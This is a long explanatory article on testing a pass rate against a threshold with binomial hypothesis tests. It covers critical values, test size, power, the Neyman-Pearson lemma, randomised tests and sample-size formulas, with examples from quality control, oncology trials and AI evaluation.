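# Testing a pass rate against a threshold: significance level and power in the Neyman-Pearson framework

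## What does it mean to test a pass rate against a threshold?

A threshold test for a pass rate is a statistical procedure for deciding, from a limited number of attempts, whether something succeeds more often (or less often) than a stated rate. Each attempt either passes or fails, and an evaluator decides by comparing the number of passes with a limit chosen in advance. The decision can be wrong because the count depends partly on luck, but the procedure caps how often one kind of wrong decision will occur. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed the underlying theory in a series of papers from 1928 onwards.

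Manufacturers use such tests on lots that nobody can inspect item by item. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on quality control, describes how the inspector draws a sample and accepts the lot if the number of bad items does not exceed an agreed maximum. Cancer researchers use these tests in small trials without a control group, to test whether a treatment's response rate exceeds a benchmark known from standard care. Hutson (2025), in *Optimizing One-Sample Tests for Proportions in Single- and Two-Stage Oncology Trials*, notes that quality engineers had worked out very similar schemes decades before oncologists did. In AI evaluation, *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), a study of planning in language models, now applies the same test to decide whether a model does better than random guessing.

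### The observed rate and the true rate

Suppose an AI system passes a task in 12 of 20 attempts, and someone wants to know whether its pass rate is above 50%. The observed rate is 60%, which suggests that it is.

The observed pass rate of 60% is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts in this sample. The question is about the true pass rate, p, which is the probability that one attempt passes under a stated set of tasks, prompts, tools and grading rule. We can't observe p directly. Another 20 attempts by the same system under the same conditions might well produce 9 passes, or 14, even though p had not changed.

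A fair coin comes up heads 12 or more times in 20 tosses about 25% of the time. So a system with a true rate of exactly 50%, which is not above the threshold, would do at least this well by luck in about one evaluation out of four. The probability of getting exactly 12 passes is 12.0% if the true rate is 50%, 18.0% if it is 60%, and 11.4% if it is 70%. Of these three rates, 60% fits the result best, but the result hardly distinguishes a true rate of 50% from one of 70%.

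Running more trials can change the verdict even when the observed rate stays the same. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents whose behaviour varies from run to run, gives the example of an agent that passes 45 of 50 trials against a threshold of 85%. The observed rate is 90%, but the verdict is "inconclusive". That seems right, because an agent with a true rate of exactly 85% would pass 45 or more of 50 trials about 22% of the time. With 180 passes in 200 trials, the observed rate is still 90%, but the verdict is a pass.

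### The binomial model

These probabilities all come from one formula. Let n be the number of attempts and X the number of passes. Then the probability of exactly x passes is

P(X = x) = C(n, x) · pˣ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n attempts are the passes. Any one particular sequence with x passes and n − x failures has probability pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ, and the order makes no difference. For 12 passes in 20 attempts there are 125,970 such sequences. At p = 0.5 each of them has probability 1 in 1,048,576, and the product is the 12.0% above. Statisticians call this the binomial distribution.

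The formula rests on three assumptions, and an evaluation can violate any of them.

The number of attempts has to be fixed in advance. Someone who keeps going until the twelfth pass is running a different experiment, because the random quantity is then the number of attempts, which follows a different distribution. Lehmann and Romano's *Testing Statistical Hypotheses*, the standard graduate text, treats that scheme separately for this reason.

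The probability of passing also has to be the same on every attempt. This is reasonable if the system repeats one task under unchanged conditions, or if each attempt uses a separate random draw from a large pool of tasks. In the second case, p is the average pass rate over the pool.

Finally, the attempts must be independent, meaning that the outcome of one must not alter the chances of another. Evaluators should argue for this, and some do. *AgenticPosesRanker* (2026) tests an AI agent that picks the correct way for a small molecule to sit in a protein, and argues that its ten cases are independent because they involve different proteins and different molecules with no shared structural or chemical features. Similarly, Lehmann and Romano apply the binomial formula to the number of defective items from a factory, supposing that the production process is stable, so that each item is an independent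 trial with the same chance of a defect.

### Two hypotheses and two errors

A test begins with two competing claims about p. The null hypothesis is the claim that stands unless the data give sufficient reason to reject it. The alternative hypothesis is the claim that the evaluator accepts on rejecting the null. In the example the threshold, written p₀, is 50%, and the hypotheses are

- null hypothesis: p ≤ 0.5
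- alternative hypothesis: p > 0.5

This is an above-threshold test, because a rejection supports the claim that the rate is above the threshold. A below-threshold test swaps the two claims and rejects when there are few passes. The choice between them determines which claim has to be proved.

The evaluator can now go wrong in two ways. Rejecting a null hypothesis that is true is a type I error: here, announcing that the system passes more than half the time when it does not. Failing to reject a null hypothesis that is false is a type II error: the system really does pass more than half the time, and the evaluator misses it. (The probability of avoiding a type II error, at a given true rate, is the test's power.)

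In Neyman and Pearson's approach, the evaluator picks a number α, the significance level, and considers only tests whose probability of a type I error is at most α whenever the null hypothesis is true. The example uses α = 5%. Lehmann and Romano call the choice of level "usually somewhat arbitrary" and trace the popularity of 1% and 5% to a wish to cut down the printed tables that statisticians once needed.

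### Finding the critical value

The evaluator still has to choose the critical value, c, and will reject the null hypothesis if the system passes c times or more. A lower c makes rejection easier and type I errors more likely, so the evaluator chooses the smallest c that keeps the probability of a type I error within 5%.

Take a system exactly at the threshold, with p = 0.5, and add up the binomial probabilities from the top.

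| Passes in 20 attempts | Probability of at least this many if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.2517 |
| 13 | 0.1316 |
| 14 | 0.0577 |
| 15 | 0.0207 |
| 16 | 0.0059 |

A limit of 14 would produce a false rejection 5.77% of the time, which is over the cap, but a limit of 15 would reduce that to 2.07%. The critical value is therefore 15, three more than the 12 passes observed earlier.

*The Depth Ceiling* uses the same rule with a different threshold, 1/k, where k is the number of options a model has to guess from. The study tabulates the lowest accuracy that permits rejection for various sample sizes and significance levels. These accuracies are in effect critical values, written as percentages.

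The evaluator chose a significance level of 5%, but the test's type I error probability was at most 2.07%. This maximum is called the test's size. For counts, the size is usually below α because the cutoff must be a whole number, so it can move from 14 passes to 15 but not to anything in between. According to Statlect's *Size of a test*, a page in an online statistics textbook, many authors use "size" and "level" as synonyms. This is unhelpful with small samples, where the two can differ widely. Hutson discusses a prostate cancer trial with 15 patients, a benchmark response rate of 5% and a significance level of 10%. The researchers required at least three responses, which gave an actual type I error probability of 3.62%. Requiring only two would have raised it to about 17%.

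The steps get finer as the sample grows. *CamSpokenNLI* (2026), an evaluation resource for two language varieties spoken in Cameroon, tests whether a model's accuracy on 114 items exceeds one third, the accuracy expected from guessing. The critical value for this test is 47 correct answers, and the size is 4.7%, close to the nominal 5%.

All of these calculations use exact binomial probabilities. A common shortcut approximates them with the normal curve. NIST's *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?*, a page in the US standards institute's handbook for engineers, subtracts the threshold p₀ from the observed rate and divides by √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n). An above-threshold test at the 5% level rejects if the result is at least 1.645. For 14 passes in 20 and a threshold of 50%, the result is 0.2/0.112, or about 1.79, so the approximate test rejects, even though the exact probability of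 a false rejection at that limit is 5.77%, which exceeds 5%. This example illustrates why NIST offers the approximation only for samples larger than 30. *AgenticPosesRanker*, with ten cases and a threshold of about 7.7%, uses the exact test for the same reason.

### Why the threshold is the worst case

The null hypothesis includes every true rate from 0 to 50%, but the table covers only a system at exactly 50%. We still need to explain why that one case is enough.

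We can model each attempt by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and counting a pass if the number is below the system's true pass rate. Suppose two systems, with true rates of 40% and 50%, get the same 20 random numbers. The 50% system passes every attempt that the 40% system passes, because any number below 0.4 is also below 0.5. It also passes when the number is between 0.4 and 0.5. Its total is therefore never lower, so whenever the 40% system reaches 15 passes, the 50% system does too.

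The probability of reaching 15 therefore rises with the true rate. It is 0.004% at a true rate of 30%, 0.16% at 40%, 0.64% at 45% and 2.07% at 50%. The chance of a false rejection is greatest at the threshold, the highest rate the null hypothesis allows, so a test that keeps this chance within the cap there also does so at every lower rate. Lehmann and Romano prove the general version of this result for a broad class of distributions that includes the binomial.

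So the evaluator doesn't need to assume how far below the threshold the system might be, but the stated error probability is a worst case. If the system's true pass rate is well under 50%, the probability of a false rejection is much lower than 2.07%.

### The same decision through the p-value

Many published evaluations report a p-value instead of a critical value. For an above-threshold test, the p-value is the probability of getting at least as many passes as the evaluator observed if the true pass rate were exactly at the threshold. (The "p" in "p-value" is not the true pass rate p.) The evaluator rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at most α.

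The right-hand column of the table above lists p-values. With a cutoff of 0.05, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis at fifteen passes, where the p-value is 0.0207, but not at fourteen, where it is 0.0577. Comparing the p-value with 0.05 always gives the same decision as comparing the number of passes with the critical value, because the p-value falls as passes increase and first reaches 0.05 or less at the critical value.

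The p-value is useful to readers who would have chosen a different α. Lehmann and Romano define it as the smallest significance level at which the data would lead to rejection. A reader who had chosen 10% beforehand can see from the p-value of 0.0577 that 14 passes would have been enough to reject. Lehmann and Romano think p-values are typically the better choice in scientific work, but that a fixed level is unavoidable when an immediate practical decision depends on the result.

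With a fixed significance level, a small difference in score can change the verdict. In one condition of *CamSpokenNLI*, three runs on the same 114 items got 46, 50 and 47 right, with p-values of 0.070, 0.012 and 0.047. The third run was significant and the first was not, but a difference of one correct answer is too small to conclude that the first model was guessing and the third wasn't.

A failure to reject does not establish the null hypothesis either. In NIST's example, a factory tries a new way of processing silicon wafers and finds 26 defects in 200, or 13%, against a historical rate of at most 10%. The test statistic is 1.414, below the critical value of 1.645, so the factory cannot conclude that the new method is worse. NIST adds that it may still be worse, but that showing this would take more evidence. Similarly, the system with 12 passes in 20 has a p-value of 0.25, so the evaluator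 cannot claim that its true rate exceeds 50%. They also cannot claim that the rate is 50% or lower, since a system with a true rate of 60% would fall short of the 15 passes needed to reject in about seven evaluations out of eight.

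## Why cap one error first and then maximise power?

Rejecting at 15 or more passes out of 20 keeps the probability of a type I error under 5%, but so do many other rules. An evaluator could look only at the first five attempts and reject if all five pass. A system with a true rate of 50% would pass all five one time in 32, or 3.1%. An evaluator could also ignore the system, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and reject if it is below 0.05. All three rules keep the error probability at or below 5%, so the cap alone gives no reason to count passes.

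The rules differ in how often they detect a system that is above the threshold. If the true rate is 70%, the evaluator who counts passes rejects 41.6% of the time, the one who looks at five attempts 16.8%, and the one who uses a random number 5%. In the Neyman-Pearson framework, we choose the rule with the greatest power among those that stay within the cap.

### Tests with only a null hypothesis

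Statisticians in the early 1920s did not usually make this comparison. Bartlett, in *Neyman and the Theory of Statistical Inference*, notes that R. A. Fisher, who developed many of the significance tests then in use, tended to discuss them purely in terms of the null hypothesis. A researcher would pick some feature of the data, such as the average or the spread, work out how improbable the observed value was if the null hypothesis were true, and reject the null hypothesis if the probability was small enough. The procedure gave no guidance on which feature to pick.

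This bothered Egon Pearson, who wrote to William Gosset ("Student") in search of a general principle, according to Lehmann's *Jerzy Neyman* (1994), a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences. Gosset replied that people would be inclined to reject a hypothesis that makes the sample very improbable if some alternative gives the sample a more reasonable probability. Pearson later said that he got the idea of introducing alternatives from this letter, which Bartlett dates to 11 May 1926. That autumn Pearson wrote to Neyman about the problem, and they began to work on it together.

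Neyman and Pearson (1928), in *On the Use and Interpretation of Certain Test Criteria*, explained why a sample's small probability under the null hypothesis is not enough reason to reject it. Someone who considers nothing else can always find a criterion by which the sample looks extreme. For example, if the true pass rate is 50%, every exact sequence of 20 passes and failures has the same probability, about one in a million. An evaluator who has just seen a sequence with 12 passes could propose to reject the 50% hypothesis whenever that exact sequence occurs. This rule rejects the hypothesis with a type I error probability of only about one in a million, but it is worthless because the same sequence would be slightly less probable if the true rate were 70%.

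### Rules that are seldom wrong

*On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) begins with a disagreement between two French mathematicians. Joseph Bertrand had asked whether stars that look close together from the earth really form a system. The usual method was to calculate how improbable such a grouping would be by chance, and Bertrand thought no test of this kind could give reliable results. Émile Borel thought such a test could, provided the researcher chose a suitable feature of the data.

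Neyman and Pearson suspected that Bertrand and Borel were answering different questions. They agreed with Bertrand that a test cannot establish whether these particular stars form a system, because they thought no test based on probability theory can by itself provide valuable evidence about the truth of a particular hypothesis. But they agreed with Borel that efficient tests are possible if a researcher only wants a rule for making decisions such that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong". Someone who follows such a rule might reject true hypotheses no more than once in a hundred times, and reject false ones often enough for the rule to be useful.

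Controlling long-run error rates suits some applications better than others. Birnbaum (1977) describes industrial acceptance sampling as the standard example, and mentions a lamp manufacturer who must decide from a sample whether to put a batch on the market. A manufacturer with hundreds of batches has good reason to care how often the rule errs. It is less clear what these error rates mean to someone who evaluates one system once. Fisher attacked Neyman's view that statistics should guide behaviour and not belief. The mathematics below is the same under either view.

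### Why treat the two errors differently?

The two errors can have very different consequences. Neyman and Pearson recall Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and the ethical views of the time. Mathematicians can show how to control the risks, but Neyman and Pearson leave it to the investigator to decide how to balance them.

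That is a reason to treat the errors unequally, but the reason to cap one of them is more practical. The claim that p is exactly 0.5 fixes the probability of every possible result, so an evaluator can calculate the probability of a type I error and make it as small as they like by rejecting the claim for fewer of those results. The probability of a type II error depends on the true rate, which could be anything above 50%. In 1928, Neyman and Pearson already called this error the harder one to control.

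With a fixed number of attempts, the evaluator can't reduce both error probabilities by moving the critical value. Raising it from 14 to 15 brings the type I error probability under the cap, but if the true rate is 70%, it raises the type II error probability from 39.2% to 58.4%. Neyman and Pearson therefore proposed fixing the type I error probability and then making the type II error probability as small as possible.

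The choice of test can matter even when both candidates look sensible. One example in the 1933 paper concerns five measurements from a normal distribution whose mean is known. The researcher wants to know whether the standard deviation is larger than some stated value, and sets the type I error probability at 1%. Neyman and Pearson suspected that researchers had often used the sample variance here, which measures spread around the average of the five measurements. The best test measures spread around the known mean. Both tests use the same five measurements and have the same type I error probability, but the best test is more likely to detect a larger standard deviation. If the true standard deviation is twice the stated value, the test based on the sample variance misses this 49% of the time, against 42% for the best test. If it is three times the stated value, the figures are 17% and 11%.

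### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

Finding the best test without trying them all is easiest when both hypotheses are simple. A simple hypothesis specifies the probability of every possible result. "The true rate is 50%" is simple, whereas "the true rate is above 50%" is composite, because it covers many rates.

Let f₀(x) be the probability of result x under the null hypothesis and f₁(x) its probability under the alternative. The likelihood ratio, f₁(x)/f₀(x), is large when the result is much more probable under the alternative than under the null hypothesis. This comparison is close to what Gosset had suggested.

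By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, if a test rejects exactly when f₁(x) is greater than k·f₀(x), for some positive number k, then no test with the same or a smaller type I error probability has greater power.

Lehmann and Romano explain the idea with a shopper on a limited budget, who gets the most for the money by ranking goods by value per dollar and buying from the top of the list. The evaluator can choose which results lead to rejection in the same way. Each result x adds f₀(x) to the type I error probability, which corresponds to its price, and f₁(x) to the power, which corresponds to its value. The budget corresponds to α. Here are f₀(x) and f₁(x) for 20 attempts, with a null hypothesis of 50% and an alternative of 70%.

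| Passes | Price: probability if p = 0.5 | Value: probability if p = 0.7 | Value divided by price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.1201 | 0.1144 | 0.95 |
| 13 | 0.0739 | 0.1643 | 2.2 |
| 14 | 0.0370 | 0.1916 | 5.2 |
| 15 | 0.0148 | 0.1789 | 12.1 |
| 16 | 0.0046 | 0.1304 | 28.2 |
| 17 | 0.0011 | 0.0716 | 65.9 |

A result of 20 passes adds the most power per percentage point of type I error, followed by 19, and so on down. If the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis for any result from 15 to 20, the type I error rate is 2.07%, which is within the 5% cap. Rejecting it at 14 as well would add 3.70 percentage points and exceed the cap.

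The proof takes only a few lines. Let T(x) be 1 if the likelihood-ratio test rejects at x and 0 if it does not, and let S(x) be the same for any rival test. Now consider the product

[T(x) − S(x)] · [f₁(x) − k·f₀(x)].

Where the likelihood-ratio test rejects, f₁(x) − k·f₀(x) is positive and T(x) − S(x) is either 0 or 1. Everywhere else, f₁(x) − k·f₀(x) is zero or negative and T(x) − S(x) is either 0 or −1. So the product is never negative. Adding up T(x)·f₁(x) over all results gives the power of the likelihood-ratio test, and adding up T(x)·f₀(x) gives its type I error probability. The same goes for S. The sum of the products is therefore

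(power of T − power of S) − k · (type I error of T − type I error of S) ≥ 0.

If the rival's type I error probability is no larger than that of T, the term multiplied by k is zero or positive, so the difference in power must be too. This proves the lemma. Lecture notes from Louisiana State University derive it from the same inequality.

Neyman and Pearson had been using likelihood ratios since 1928, at Pearson's suggestion, but according to Lehmann, Neyman thought the approach was somewhat ad hoc. In February 1930 he wrote to Pearson that he had found "a rigorous argument in favour of the likelihood method", which was to fix the type I error probability and maximise the power. A month later he had the general solution for two simple hypotheses.

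### Why the best rule counts passes

Now apply the lemma to pass-fail attempts. Suppose that the null hypothesis gives a true rate of p₀ and the alternative a higher rate, p₁. For any sequence with x passes in n attempts, the likelihood ratio is

[p₁ˣ(1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ˣ] / [p₀ˣ(1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ˣ].

This formula does not depend on the order of the passes, so two sequences of the same length with 14 passes each have the same ratio. Changing one failure into a pass multiplies the ratio by p₁(1 − p₀) / [p₀(1 − p₁)], which is greater than 1 whenever p₁ is greater than p₀. With rates of 50% and 70%, each extra pass multiplies it by 7/3. The ratio therefore rises with the number of passes, so rejecting when the ratio is greater than k is equivalent to rejecting at c or more passes, for some cutoff c.

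The evaluator can find c without knowing p₁. Each extra pass multiplies the ratio by 1.5 if the alternative is 60% and by 9 if it is 90%, but more passes rank higher in either case. The evaluator can therefore go down the same list for every alternative. The amount each result on the list adds to the false positive rate depends only on n and p₀, so the cutoff is 15 passes whether the evaluator wants to detect a true rate of 60% or 90%.

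### From one alternative to all of them

A test is uniformly most powerful at level α if its type I error rate is at most α and no other test that meets this cap has greater power at any true rate covered by the alternative hypothesis. In general there is no reason to expect such a test to exist, because the best test against one alternative is often a poor test against another.

For the one-sided question about a pass rate, a single test is most powerful against every higher rate. Suppose the evaluator can make the probability of wrongly rejecting p = p₀ exactly α, which with counts takes a further device, described below. The lemma then shows that the cut-off rule is the most powerful test of p = p₀ against any single higher rate. Since the rule is the same whichever higher rate is chosen, it is the most powerful against all of them.

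The null hypothesis also includes all the rates below p₀. The cut-off rule respects the cap at those rates too, because p₀ is the worst case. Requiring competing rules to respect the cap at every rate up to p₀, rather than only at p₀ itself, can remove competitors but cannot add any. Since the cut-off rule beat all the competitors in the larger set, it also beats those that remain.

This argument relies on only one property of the binomial distribution, which is that the likelihood ratio rises with the number of passes. A family of distributions has a monotone likelihood ratio if there is some summary of the data such that, for any two parameter values, the ratio of the probability of the data under the higher value to that under the lower value never falls as the summary increases. The Karlin-Rubin theorem states that, in any such family, a cut-off rule on that summary is uniformly most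 powerful for a one-sided question. The theorem is named after Karlin and Rubin, whose *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio* (1956) treats a much wider class of decision problems and lists the binomial, normal and Poisson distributions among its examples.

Lehmann and Romano show that the property also holds when an inspector draws items without replacement from a finite lot, where the binomial formula doesn't apply. They mention the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, as a case where the property fails. Shifting the curve to the right makes large observations more likely, but an extremely large observation is almost equally probable before and after the shift. The ratio therefore rises and then falls back towards 1.

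Where a uniformly most powerful test exists, the same test is best for two evaluators even if they disagree about how good the system probably is if it is above the threshold. Neyman and Pearson pointed out in 1933 that, once the type I error probability is fixed, even exact prior probabilities for the alternatives would not lead to a better test. Lehmann and Romano add that, among all tests with the same probability of rejection at p₀, the cut-off rule has the lowest probability of rejection at every lower rate. Its power above the threshold therefore does not come at the expense of more errors below it.

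### Why there is no best two-sided test

Suppose instead that the evaluator asks whether the true rate differs from 50% in either direction. The most powerful rule against an alternative of 70% rejects when there are many passes, but the most powerful rule against 30% rejects when there are few, because each extra pass then lowers the likelihood ratio. No single rule is most powerful against both alternatives, so no uniformly most powerful test exists.

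The usual compromise is to reject at either end, for example at 15 or more passes or at 5 or fewer. If the true rate is 50%, each end has a probability of 2.07%, so the type I error probability is 4.14%. If the true rate is 70%, the power is still 41.6%, because such a system almost never gets 5 passes or fewer. Adding the lower end doubles the type I error probability and lets the evaluator detect a rate of 30%, but it adds almost no power at 70%.

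Neyman and Pearson found the same difficulty when testing the mean of a normal distribution. They thought the likelihood ratio gave a good compromise here, but wrote that the general question of how to choose a test "remains open". Later theory often considers only what Bartlett describes as unbiased tests, whose power never falls below their size. This excludes a rule that rejects the hypothesis only when the observed pass rate is high, since it would hardly ever detect a true rate of 30%.

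A comparison with a threshold usually needs only a one-sided test, so an evaluator can often avoid this problem. But they have to choose the direction before seeing the data. If they first see whether there are more or fewer than ten passes and then pick the more promising one-sided test, they are using the two-sided rule. Their type I error probability at a true rate of 50% is then 4.14%, not the 2.07% they would report.

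### The randomised test

The evaluator still has 2.93 percentage points of the budget left, too little to buy all of the next result on the list, 14 passes. In theory they can buy part of it. They reject at 15 or more passes, and if there are exactly 14 they reject with probability

(0.05 − 0.0207) / 0.0370 ≈ 0.79.

This means drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and rejecting if it is below 0.79, which makes the type I error probability exactly 5%.

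The need for randomising is clearer with smaller samples. Lecture notes from Simon Fraser University give an example with three attempts and a null hypothesis of a 50% pass rate. Rejecting only at three passes gives a type I error probability of 12.5%, while rejecting at two or more gives 50%. To reach 25%, the evaluator always rejects at three passes and rejects at two with probability 1/3.

The randomised test is uniformly most powerful at level 5%. The plain rule of rejecting at 15 or more is most powerful only among tests whose type I error probability is at most 2.07%. Modern textbook versions of the lemma usually include the random draw from the start, as does Evans (2026) in *Theory of Statistical Inference*.

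The gain in power is large.

| True pass rate | Probability of rejecting at 15 or more passes | With rejection at 14 passes 79% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| 60% | 12.6% | 22.4% |
| 70% | 41.6% | 56.8% |
| 80% | 80.4% | 89.1% |

Practitioners nevertheless decline to use the randomised test, because two evaluators with identical data could reach opposite verdicts by drawing different random numbers. An evaluator who disliked the verdict could quietly draw again. Evaluators would also be reluctant to tell a developer that its system got 14 passes and that chance decided the verdict.

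The evaluator doesn't need a random number generator to do this. They could also reject at 14 passes whenever the first attempt was a pass, because 70% of all sequences with 14 passes in 20 begin with a pass, whatever the true rate. The type I error probability would then be 4.66%, still within the cap, and the power at a true rate of 70% would rise from 41.6% to 55.0%. By the standards of the theory, this rule is better than the plain one. But once we know there were 14 passes, their order carries no information about the true rate. The evaluator would be using the first attempt as a random number generator, so this rule is no easier to defend than the one that uses a real generator.

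An evaluator who declines the randomised test loses power, as the difference between the two columns of the table shows. At a true rate of 70%, the loss is about 15 percentage points. Lehmann and Romano observe that people in practice often prefer to change the significance level to one that needs no random draw. Here the nearest such levels are 2.07% and 5.77%. An evaluator who can accept the slightly higher level could adopt it openly and reject at 14 or more passes, which gives a power of 60.8% at a true rate of 70%. They have to choose this level before they see the data, because raising the cap after getting 14 passes would be changing it to fit the result.

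### Would it be better to weigh the errors?

Capping one error and minimising the other is not the only way to set up the problem. An evaluator might say that a type I error is w times as bad as a type II error, and then choose the test that minimises

w · (type I error probability) + (type II error probability).

Trading one error off against the other seems more natural in some ways, because a 5% cap on the type I error probability prevents an evaluator from letting it rise to 6%, even if this would greatly reduce the type II error probability.

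The inequality in the proof of the lemma also solves this problem. Power is 1 minus the type II error probability, so the inequality can be rearranged to

k · (type I error of T) + (type II error of T) ≤ k · (type I error of S) + (type II error of S).

The rival S can be any test, with any type I error probability. So the evaluator who weighs the errors should also use a likelihood-ratio test, with k equal to w. For a pass rate, this is again a rule that rejects at c or more passes. Neyman and Pearson derived their own test by minimising a weighted combination of this kind and then choosing the weight that gave the required type I error probability.

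The critical value changes. Suppose the alternative is 70% and the two errors are equally bad, so w is 1. The evaluator should then reject whenever the likelihood ratio is above 1. The table of prices and values shows that in 20 attempts the ratio is above 1 at 13 or more passes. The next table compares this rule with the 5% cap for 20 and 100 attempts.

| Attempts | How the evaluator sets the rule | Reject at | Type I error if p = 0.5 | Type II error if p = 0.7 |
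|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | cap of 5% | 15 | 2.1% | 58.4% |
| 20 | equal weights | 13 | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| 100 | cap of 5% | 59 | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| 100 | equal weights | 61 | 1.8% | 2.1% |

With 20 attempts, the cap makes it harder to reject than weighting the two errors equally would. The likelihood ratios at 14 and 15 passes are about 5 and 12, so the evaluator who rejects at 15 is acting as if a type I error were between 5 and 12 times as bad as a type II error. With 100 attempts, the cap makes it easier to reject. The likelihood ratio at 59 passes is only 0.34, so the same evaluator is now acting as if a type I error were at most about a third as bad. It is hard to see why someone's view of the two errors should change in this way just because they could run more attempts.

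This is a good objection to using 5% every time, but not to the cut-off rule. Lehmann and Romano prove that cut-off rules, with a random draw at the boundary where needed, are sufficient for a much wider range of problems. The loss from each error can vary with the true rate in almost any way, as long as rejecting is the worse decision below the threshold and the better one above it. Then, for any other test, some cut-off rule has an expected loss that is no higher at every true rate. In their view, setting a significance level is a simple way to pick one of these rules.

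The weighted approach also requires more information. The evaluator needs a value for w, which people with different interests will dispute, and a specific alternative such as 70%. If the alternative were 60%, the rule of rejecting at 15 would correspond to a weight between 3.4 and 5.0, not between 5 and 12. Evaluators who want to minimise their expected losses would also need a prior probability for each hypothesis. Neyman and Pearson doubted that vague prior opinions could enter the test as numbers, and left them for the investigator's final judgment. A cap on the type I error requires none of these inputs, and anyone who knows n, p₀ and c can check it.

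I think this is the better argument for the cap, especially when those who run a test and those who must rely on it do not trust each other's judgment. But it gives no reason to set the cap at 5% in particular. Lehmann and Romano advise anyone choosing α to look at the test's power too, and to consider a much higher level, such as 10% or 20%, if the power would otherwise be too low. With 20 attempts, a threshold of 50% and a cap of 20%, the evaluator would reject at 13 or more passes, the same cutoff that equal weights give for an alternative of 70%.

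## How many attempts are needed to detect a real difference?

If 20 attempts give too little power, an evaluator can either raise the significance level and accept more type I errors, or run more attempts. Before working out how many attempts to run, the evaluator must decide which differences from the threshold matter, because no feasible number will detect every difference.

### The power function

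The power function gives the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis at every possible true pass rate. For a test that rejects at c or more passes in n attempts, it is the sum of the binomial probabilities from c up to n:

power at p = Σ C(n, x) · pˣ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ, for x = c, c + 1, …, n.

With 20 attempts, a threshold of 50% and a critical value of 15, it takes these values:

| True pass rate | Probability of rejecting | Probability of not rejecting |
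|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.021 | 0.979 |
| 55% | 0.055 | 0.945 |
| 60% | 0.126 | 0.874 |
| 70% | 0.416 | 0.584 |
| 80% | 0.804 | 0.196 |
| 90% | 0.989 | 0.011 |

The type I error probability is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the true pass rate is 50%. The type II error probability is the probability of not rejecting it when the true pass rate is one of the higher rates.

This test will almost certainly detect a system that passes 90% of the time, but it will miss one that passes 70% of the time more than half the time. A'Hern (2001), in *Sample size tables for exact single-stage phase II designs*, notes that clinical trials generally aim for a power of at least 80%. With 20 attempts, the test reaches that power only if the true pass rate is at least about 80%, which is 30 percentage points above the threshold.

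### Rates too close to the threshold

If the true rate is 51%, the null hypothesis is false, but this test rejects it only 2.6% of the time. The randomised test rejects it 6.0% of the time, which is the most any test can achieve with 20 attempts and a 5% cap.

The power function is a polynomial in p, so it has no jumps. It is at most α at the threshold and can only be slightly higher just above it. More attempts make the curve steeper, but power stays low for rates close enough to the threshold. With 1,000 attempts, the test would detect a true rate of 51% about 15% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 15,450 attempts, and even then the test would still rarely detect a true rate of 50.1%.

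An evaluator therefore can't ask for high power against every rate above the threshold. Lehmann and Romano divide the possible rates into three groups. In the first, the null hypothesis is true, and the cap on type I errors applies. The second is the indifference zone, where the advantages and disadvantages of the two decisions roughly balance and the evaluator requires no particular power. In the third, the rate is so far from the null hypothesis that failing to reject would be a serious error, and the evaluator requires a stated power.

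The evaluator chooses a second pass rate, p₁, above the threshold p₀. A test designed to have 80% power at p₁ also has at least 80% power at every higher rate, because power rises with the true pass rate, p. The range between p₀ and p₁ is called the indifference zone.

Hodges and Lehmann (1954) proposed a different treatment of small differences. They would expand the hypothesis to include nearby values whose difference from it has no practical importance, and apply the cap on type I errors to those values too. In an above-threshold test this amounts to raising the threshold, so an evaluator who does not care about the difference between 50% and 55% would test against 55%. But the power function has no jump at 55% either, so this evaluator still needs an indifference zone above the new threshold.

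The two rates should depend on how the result will be used. A'Hern describes a study of whether doctors could collect enough fluid from the breast to look for biochemical changes related to cancer. A success rate of about 95% would have made the technique suitable for routine use, while 70% or less would have been unacceptable. Because these rates are far apart, the study could be small. The researchers planned 19 attempts and required at least 17 successes, which gave a power of 93% at a true rate of 95%.

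Others set p₁ to the rate they expect. SAS, a maker of statistical software, gives the example of an airline with a new scheduling system. Under the old system, 30% of flights on a route arrived late, and the airline predicts 20% under the new one. With 119 flights, the power is 80% if the prediction is right, but it rises to about 92% if the true rate is 18% and falls to 62% if it is 22%. A forecast that is wrong by two percentage points can leave the study with much less power than planned. This is a good reason to choose a p₁ that differs from the threshold by the smallest amount that would matter, since the test then has less than the planned power only for differences too small to matter.

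### A formula for the number of attempts

Once α, the required power, p₀ and p₁ are fixed, a normal approximation gives the number of attempts, n. If the true rate is p, the observed rate varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and its distribution is close to normal for large n.

Let z_α be the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable exceeds with probability α. Let z_β be the same for β, the type II error probability that the evaluator will tolerate at p₁. For α = 5%, z_α is 1.645. For 80% power, β is 20% and z_β is 0.842.

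To respect the cap, the observed rate at which the evaluator starts to reject must be z_α standard deviations above p₀:

p₀ + z_α · √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

To reach the required power, the same cutoff must be z_β standard deviations below p₁:

p₁ − z_β · √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n).

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives

n = [ (z_α · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]².

For a threshold of 50% and p₁ = 70%, the numerator is 1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.458, or about 1.208. Dividing by 0.2 and squaring gives 36.5, so the evaluator needs 37 attempts. For p₁ = 60%, the numerator is 1.235. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 152.5, so the evaluator needs 153.

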